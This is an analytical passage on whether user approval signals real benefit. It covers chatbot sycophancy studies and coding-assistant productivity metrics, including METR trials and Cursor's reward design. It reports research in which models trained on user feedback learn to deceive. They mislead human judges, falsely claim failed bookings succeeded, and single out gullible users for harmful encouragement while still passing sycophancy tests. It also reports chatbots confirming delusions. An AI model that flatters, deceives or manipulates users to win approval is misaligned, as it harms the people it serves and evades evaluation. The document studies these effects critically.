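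The 2026 figures are the share of a model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policy in difficult simulated conversations, so higher is better. OpenAI considered both 2026 models largely comparable with their predecessors on emotional reliance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. But a chatbot can praise a bad business idea without making users emotionally reliant on it, so these results are a poor substitute for a sycophancy score. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't check whether the behaviour that caused the rollback has continued to decline.

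OpenAI has improved its A/B tests and now uses them to look for undesirable answers about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, as well as to measure what users like. The tests suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant might be worse on emotional reliance than the October model, and OpenAI disclosed this when it released the model. A company that promises to consider blocking a release can still launch a model with a small regression, and this model did better than the August version.

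GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, with 90.1% of its messages complying with policy compared with 96.7%. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model on real users, and released it with a commitment to keep monitoring. As in April 2025, a test on users gave a better result than another check, but this one measured bad answers instead of approval, so its result is a much more relevant reason for reassurance.

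A/B tests may be a weak check for harmful answers. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 addendum that such answers are so rare, and its A/B tests so small, that the estimates have wide margins of error. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and a test collects 100,000 answers from each version. The old version would produce about 10 harmful answers and a version that was 50% worse would produce about 15, a difference that chance alone often produces.

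OpenAI has since added a check that doesn't depend on live users. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes giving a candidate model the contexts of realistic past conversations and examining how it responds. OpenAI had piloted similar estimates with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Such a simulation could have exposed HH's flattery before release if someone had thought to grade the answers for it. It can't show how months of flattery would affect users.

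Some users wanted GPT-4o back even after OpenAI had a less sycophantic model, GPT-5. They found GPT-5 colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o after hearing from paying users who preferred it or needed more time to switch. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Because these users said they wanted GPT-4o, showing that it served them badly would require evidence other than their approval.

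## Whether users' approval of chatbot answers tracks their benefit

A user can test a chatbot's corrected spreadsheet formula before rating the answer, but she can't do the same with advice on whether to confront her sister about money. If she clicks thumbs-up before the talk, it may be because the answer seemed sensible, had a tone she liked, relieved her, or agreed with her, but she doesn't yet know whether the advice worked. If the talk goes badly, the developer will find out only if she goes back to the old conversation and says so, which she has little reason to do.

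Ratings also have the same selection problem as surveys, because they come only from users who choose to respond. Most probably come from people with strong feelings about an answer and from a few habitual raters, since someone who rates fifty answers supplies as much data as fifty people who rate one each.

One group's share of the ratings can change even when that group's experience doesn't. Suppose a company receives 1,000 ratings a month, 50 of them about conversations with distressed users. If the model gets better at coding and 500 people who used to complain about broken code stop rating, those 50 ratings rise from 5% to 10% of the total.

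Researchers can avoid this selection by randomly assigning people to different kinds of answers and having everyone rate the answers they get. They can also use the ratings that users choose to give and examine the rated conversations.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Another language model judged whether each answer affirmed the user's action.

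| Material given to the models | Human endorsement | Average for the models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | – | 47% |

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

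The article's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and the 87% in the table is 39 plus 48. The rates leave out answers that took no clear position. On the general requests, the typical model took a position in only about 900 of its 3,027 answers.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The researchers chose posts that readers had condemned, so the human endorsement rate had to be zero, and a model that judged at random would have endorsed about half of them. The general requests are better evidence because humans endorsed some of those actions and rejected others, and the models still endorsed far more than humans did.

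Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, each based on a Reddit post in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not to. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

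| Outcome | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer who ran the third experiment as an A/B test and recorded only ratings and intended return visits would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot. But when participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

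These results show that approval and willingness to make amends can move in opposite directions, but it is less certain that the sycophantic chatbot left people worse off. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The effect on willingness to make amends was also smallest there. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and didn't follow up on the relationships. They also didn't include a neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsing them. The difference could therefore arise partly because criticism made people more conciliatory and annoyed them enough to lower their ratings.

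### Ratings of conversations with potential for harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, provides evidence from ordinary use. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, signs that a conversation could have one of these effects.

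The study used 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, collected over about a week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. The most common severe type was potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

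Anthropic deletes most conversations after a limited time but keeps user-rated ones longer. The researchers therefore graded a second sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and compared the share that received a thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

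| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions to the chatbot | Above average | Well below average |

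The last column suggests that a rating can reflect harm when the user already knows how the advice turned out. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, regretted it, and came back to complain that the words weren't their own. They rated the advice with that knowledge. Users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory mostly still believed it, and they rated the conversation favourably.

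However, part of this pattern comes from how the researchers identified harm. For actions, a main sign of harm was expressed regret, and people who express regret are likely to give low ratings. For beliefs, the signs included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to go with high ratings.

A similar problem affects the ratings of potential harm. The classifier looked for users who deferred to Claude, and someone who trusts Claude's judgement on everything may rate all its answers highly. The data can't show how the same person would have rated a more independent-minded reply. The analysis also attaches each rating to a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user was rating. Subject matter is a less likely explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain they examined.

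The classifier is also hard to judge from its headline accuracy. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that graded everything "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates, and they published their prompts so that others could apply them to other chatbots.

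In the rated sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. This was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to those models. More vulnerable users may have started giving ratings, or complaints about simple failures may have become rarer, as in the example of the coding users.

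Training on ratings may not reproduce all their faults. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, then used the reward model for best-of-n sampling from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with n up to 32. Raising n barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model thus showed no clear preference for or against such replies, whereas users' thumbs-up ratings appeared to favour them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was noisy, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

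### Training on approval when the truth is known

What counts as harm in real conversations is debatable. Two experiments from 2024 avoided this problem by using tasks where the researchers knew the right answer or had written the users' reactions themselves.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Training rewarded answers that a stand-in for human judges would approve. The researchers then had 45 people, including teachers, editors and computing students, judge answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the question task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers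 before training and 65% afterwards. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and made up more convincing evidence.

This result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that ordinary training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages short. In about 87% of cases, the model being trained hadn't received enough of the passage to work out the answer, and the reward model hadn't received any of it. Neither model could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so sounding convincing was almost the only way left to earn a higher reward.

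Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the question task with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. They had too little computing time to test every change separately, and they didn't repeat the study with human judges. They also found cuts in the programming task but didn't run a corrected version. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real judges don't have time to read everything either.

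The original result therefore can't show what training on human approval normally does. It may still apply where neither the model nor the judge can find out what is true. This is often the case with personal advice, because the chatbot gets only one side of a dispute and the user doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they distinguish ordinary users' ratings from the paid annotators' ratings that standard training uses.

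In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models and retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it.

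The researchers then changed the second task so that most users were less likely to reward bad advice. Only the 2% whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot still rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

A developer could easily miss this. If the model encouraged harmful behaviour in 90% of conversations with the susceptible 2% and in no others, the overall rate would be 1.8%, and a check of 50 randomly chosen conversations would find about one on average. In the experiments, the manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some tasks but led to subtler manipulation in others.

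The main weakness of the study by Williams and colleagues is that they decided in advance which users would reward harmful answers. They argued that at least a small minority of real users probably would. Later evidence from Claude.ai supports that assumption, since users there often gave a thumbs-up to conversations that confirmed delusions, but it doesn't show that Claude had learned to single those users out. OpenAI's April 2025 update involved training on real ratings, but the flattery that followed was widespread enough for many users to notice within days.

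### Warmth and the user's own judgement

A critic could reply that users value warmth and know their own lives better than researchers do. Someone about to interview for a job may want encouragement more than an accurate estimate of their chances. The standards in these studies are also open to question, because Reddit readers, like chatbots, hear only one side of a quarrel, and their verdicts may reflect the norms of one online community.

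A chatbot can be warm without flattering users. It can, for example, kindly tell someone that they owe their sister an apology. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their content, making some friendly and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their behaviour did.

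The users who asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o may have missed its conversational style more than its tendency to agree with them. Their request is stronger evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up, because they had used both GPT-4o and its replacement, and many had used GPT-4o for months. But it is still a form of approval and doesn't establish that they benefited.

The argument from autonomy is harder to answer. Sharma and colleagues accept much of it, since they define disempowerment by the person's own values and don't treat deference as a harm in itself. They acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect users' robust desire to defer. Under their definition, a user who dislikes writing difficult emails, hands them over to Claude and is content with the results is not disempowered.

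Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of wellbeing, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and report that neither found a discernible long-term benefit from sustained use of AI. According to the second trial's title, people readily follow a chatbot's personal advice, but it does not improve their wellbeing. If so, people's willingness to follow the advice is a poor sign that it helps them. The trials don't show that chatbots do harm, though, and people can reasonably value a conversation that has no lasting effect on their mood.

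The argument from autonomy also depends on users knowing what they are choosing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it had only repeated their own view. In the second experiment, flattery had a greater effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. Users who want a pep talk and get one have their wishes respected, but those who want an outside opinion and get their own view back do not, even if they rate the answer just as highly.

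Asking users again after some months would help where they can see how things turned out, as with the messages that people regretted sending. It would help much less with the Claude users who had adopted a conspiracy theory, because they would probably still be grateful. To find out whether those conversations had helped them, someone would have to check whether their new beliefs were true.

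## Coding assistants: acceptance, perceived speed and measured productivity

A programmer can run an assistant's code before keeping it, so approval should be a better guide to benefit for code than for advice about a family quarrel. The simplest coding assistants show a suggestion in grey text while the programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. A company can easily record this rate for every user, but the company wants to know whether the assistant helps people produce useful software, which depends on several further steps.

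| Step | Usual record | Why the next step may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer accepts a suggestion | Acceptance rate | The suggestion is trivial or needs rewriting |
| The programmer feels faster | Survey answers | Easier work can seem quicker than it is |
| The task takes less time | Hours worked | Colleagues still have to review the result |
| Colleagues merge the code into the product | Merged pull requests | Testing or other human work holds up the release |
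| The company releases the software | Releases, new apps | Few people use it |

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it.

### What acceptance rates measure

GitHub looked for a usage metric that tracked how productive users of its assistant, Copilot, said they were. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot before its general release, and could match 2,047 replies to usage records. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as that they were more productive with Copilot, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

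Acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with this score, higher than any other usage measure. The correlation was lower for persistence, the share of accepted code that was still unchanged some time later, although persistence sounds like the more demanding test. Acceptance rate still accounted for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers, and Ziegler and colleagues recommended it only for coarse monitoring. They also compared different people with one another, and someone with simpler work may both accept more suggestions and feel more productive. A change to Copilot that raised acceptance therefore wouldn't necessarily make anyone more productive.

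A company can raise the acceptance rate without improving any suggestions, by hiding those that programmers are likely to reject. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used records from 535 programmers at Microsoft to predict which Copilot suggestions they would reject, and worked out what would have happened if Copilot had hidden those. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers had accepted 225. The filter would have hidden 529, including about 46 that they would have accepted. That leaves 179 accepted suggestions out of 471, an acceptance rate of 38%. The paper reports 45.6%, but describes this as a probable overestimate because its formula undercounts the useful suggestions lost. Programmers might well benefit from having 483 fewer bad suggestions to read, but the acceptance rate would have risen even if they didn't.

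The same paper sets out what a better measure would need. If a programmer who rejects a suggestion then has the same code to write as before, the expected saving from showing it is:

time saved = p × (W − E) − V

Here p is the chance that the programmer accepts the suggestion, W is the time needed to write the code by hand, E is the time spent editing an accepted suggestion, and V is the time spent waiting for the suggestion and checking it. Suppose a one-line suggestion has a 60% chance of acceptance, with W = 20 seconds, E = 8 and V = 6. It saves 0.6 × 12 − 6 = 1.2 seconds on average. A longer suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, W = 60, E = 20 and V = 12 saves 0.4 × 40 − 12 = 4 seconds. Ranking by acceptance would put the one-line suggestion first, even though the longer one saves more time. The researchers used acceptance anyway because they could predict it fairly well from the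 records, while their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation.

They also tried using predicted acceptance to choose *which* suggestion to show, which is best-of-n sampling with acceptance as the proxy. For each of 164 small programming problems, the candidates were the correct solution cut off at every possible point. When the prompt already contained a line or more of the solution, the top-scoring candidate often stopped within the first fifth of the solution, and in at least 40 problems it was a single token. The first word of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution, so maximizing acceptance tends to favor fragments. The predictor was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, though, and those may have been short, which could also explain the bias. The bias disappeared when the prompt contained only a description of the problem. Training a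 model on acceptance, instead of only filtering suggestions with it, rewards fragments in the same way.

### The less popular assistant

A later experiment compared acceptance with performance directly. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, mostly computing students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some had no assistant. The others had either autocomplete or a chat window, powered by one of several language models. Three models appeared in both forms:

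| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Time per task, against 400 seconds unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | −78 seconds |

People accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and were sometimes in the wrong programming language. Yet they finished tasks faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama model, which had more of its suggestions accepted but saved no time.

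According to the abstract, programmers' preferences "do not correlate with their actual performance", but three models are too few to establish this. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, and preference and performance disagree only for the two CodeLlama models. Neither the difference between those two models' acceptance rates (p = 0.19) nor the time the larger one saved compared with no assistant (p = 0.12) is statistically significant. No assistant measurably raised the number of tasks people completed.

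The persistence results here differed from GitHub's. Accepted code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed in people's programs more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the order of the times. Perhaps acceptance reflects how pleasant an assistant is to use, while persistence reflects how much work it saves. In that case, acceptance would match GitHub's survey results better than persistence would, because the survey measured how productive people felt.

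### Sixteen developers and their own estimates

METR's trial in early 2025 tested whether programmers can tell how much time a coding assistant saves them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and well known, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

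Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers had defined the tasks beforehand, so they couldn't look more productive with AI just because it led them to split a job into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

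The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes (95% interval 102 to 139) |

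After weeks of using the tools on their own projects, the developers still believed that AI had reduced the time they spent on tasks by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew which tasks were long but misjudged the difference AI made.

With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it, and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. A 44% acceptance rate would still compare well with Copilot's 27% in the GitHub survey, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because Cursor can generate much larger pieces of code at once.

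Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help;
- they knew their projects so well that there was little for AI to add;
- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI's output was unreliable;
- the AI lacked knowledge about the project that nobody had written down.

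Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, which could explain why it seemed faster, but the evidence on that was unclear.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the confidence interval barely excludes zero. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the gap fell to 19% after the researchers adjusted for the AI tasks being slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The developers reported their own hours and knew whether they had used AI, but they believed it had sped them up, so any bias in their reports probably hid part of the slowdown.

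### Small tasks and large projects

Earlier trials had found that assistants saved time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave a random group Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task, editing ten existing files to add a logging service. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes and the others took 114. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated a saving of 21%.

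| Trial | Work | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | A small program, the same for everyone | −55.8% | −89% to −21% |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | A change to unfamiliar code, the same for everyone | −21% | −40% to +3% |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Developers' own tasks in projects they knew well | +19% | +2% to +39% |

Differences in the work probably explain the order of these results. Progress in AI can't, because the newest tools gave the worst result. Thousands of public programs resemble a small web server, so language models are trained on many examples, and participants could use twelve visible tests to check exactly when they had finished. The Google engineers had to learn code they hadn't seen before, which an assistant can speed up. METR's developers already knew their code, and their work also had to satisfy a reviewer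 whose standards no test covered. Within METR's trial, the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew more about, which fits this explanation, though the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between groups of tasks.

The trials also recruited different people, and only METR's counted time spent after review. Even a precise time measurement on one standard task doesn't show whether that task is typical of programming.

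Programmers can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. In the web-server trial, participants who used Copilot estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35%, but they had worked more than twice as fast as those without it. Because programmers overestimated the benefit in one setting and underestimated it in another, their estimates can't be corrected by adjusting them all in the same direction. Perceived speed is therefore a poor standard for judging acceptance rates, though GitHub had used it as one.

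### METR's second experiment

In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a 95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR described the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown, and some summaries have reversed it.

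Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern is that the figures are biased. By late 2025, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

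Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four. If she submits only the first six, the trial measures a 5% saving, while the average across all ten is (6 × 5 + 4 × 60) / 10 = 27%. Randomization can't correct this because it applies only to submitted tasks.

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

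METR thinks that the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Both seem likely, but the developers withheld tasks they believed AI would speed up, and METR's first trial had shown how wrong such beliefs could be. The size of the bias depends on whether their judgement had improved along with the tools, which the experiment can't show. The 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes current assistants well, and METR's newer estimates are too weak to replace it.

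METR is considering several new study designs. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would again raise doubts about whether the tasks are typical. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from withholding tasks, but even more of the developers who are keenest on AI would refuse to join.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

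Companies have mostly counted output instead of timing tasks. Paradis and colleagues cite an analysis of three field experiments with 4,867 developers, which found that those with Copilot produced 26% more pull requests. Pull requests are easy to count, but developers can raise the count by splitting their work into smaller requests, especially if their employer has made it a target.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company told several hundred engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the starting level.

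Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and his colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. As in METR's first trial, AI helped less in established code. The average gain was 44% in code collections created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

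The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the increase began when each person started using AI, not when the company announced the target. But larger pull requests don't prove that more got done, because AI can write more code for the same result. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work, and took longer.

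Two rough measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and the share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. But merging involved less human review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

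Multiplying these shares by each developer's output shows that the number of pull requests per developer with a written human comment barely rose, from about eight a month to nine, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about two to fourteen. Merged pull requests had been a reasonable proxy partly because a merge meant that a colleague had looked at the code and agreed to it. By April 2026, the target figure had doubled, but a merge was weaker evidence of that review.

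The automated reviewers may be good enough to make up for this. The stable rate of cancelled changes is some evidence that they are, but it doesn't reflect unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI. It set no limits on use, and monthly spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

Human review is declining elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?*, a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, before such tools were in use. The rate on other pull requests had fallen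 to 46% of the early-2024 level, so reviewers seem to be short of time in general and not just trusting AI.

### From written code to software people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%, adding interactive agents brought the total rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to a summary of the study by MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works.

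The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to do part of the work, and that this part limits the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that a large amount of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. As an illustration, suppose software output depends equally on the amount of coding, c, and the amount of human work such as review and testing, h. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

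output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Coding and human work both start at 1, so output is 1. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise it only to 1.26. The real weights needn't be equal, but the example shows how a nearly threefold rise in commits could produce about a quarter more software. It may also explain why the company with the doubled target turned to automated review.

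Commit counts may also overstate the increase in coding if agents commit their work in smaller steps than people do. Releases may lag because a project started with an agent this spring may not be ready until next year.

The share of code that AI writes, which companies often announce, is an even worse proxy for useful output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in code by about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code presumably replaced code that people would have written. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Demirer and colleagues, who had records of which tools each developer used and didn't have to infer AI use from the code.

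Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. The new apps may still have value. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from a worse one without raising total usage. Marketplace data also leave out programs that people write for their own offices. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports growth in new software packages and public projects, and about 1.1 million public instruction files for coding agents under one common file name alone, but cautions that these counts don't establish how much more usable software exists.

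There is good evidence that people who adopt the coding agents in use in 2026 produce more code, and some evidence that they release more software. Nobody has yet shown a comparable gain for the people who use that software. A company could test for such a gain by giving agents to randomly chosen product teams for a year, then asking customers, who wouldn't know which teams had agents, whether the problems they had reported were fixed.

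## Coding models trained on users' reactions

Cursor, the code editor that most of METR's developers used, trains some of its AI models on how programmers respond to them. It did this first for Tab, its autocomplete model, and later for Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests by reading and editing files and running commands. Cursor is the only source for the results, and it hasn't published data that would let outsiders check them. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build that November.

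### Rewards for showing or hiding a suggestion

Tab tries to predict a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Often nobody could guess what the programmer will do, and Tab should show nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates how a reward can teach this:

- a suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75;
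- a suggestion that the user rejects earns −0.25;
- showing nothing earns 0.

If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward will therefore show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The expected reward is a better target than the acceptance rate. Suppose Tab has two suggestions, one with a 90% chance of acceptance and one with a 40% chance. Showing only the first gives an acceptance rate of 90% and an expected reward of 0.65. Showing both lowers the acceptance rate to 65% but raises the expected reward to 0.80. Training on the reward therefore favors showing a fairly good suggestion even when it lowers the acceptance rate.

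The 25% threshold is still a choice to treat one accepted suggestion as making up for three rejected ones. In the formula of Mozannar and colleagues, a suggestion breaks even when p equals the time spent waiting for it and checking it, divided by the time that accepting it saves. That gives 6/12, or 50%, for the one-line suggestion in the earlier example and 12/40, or 30%, for the longer one. A model using a 25% threshold would show both too readily. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size, so it may deal with this problem.

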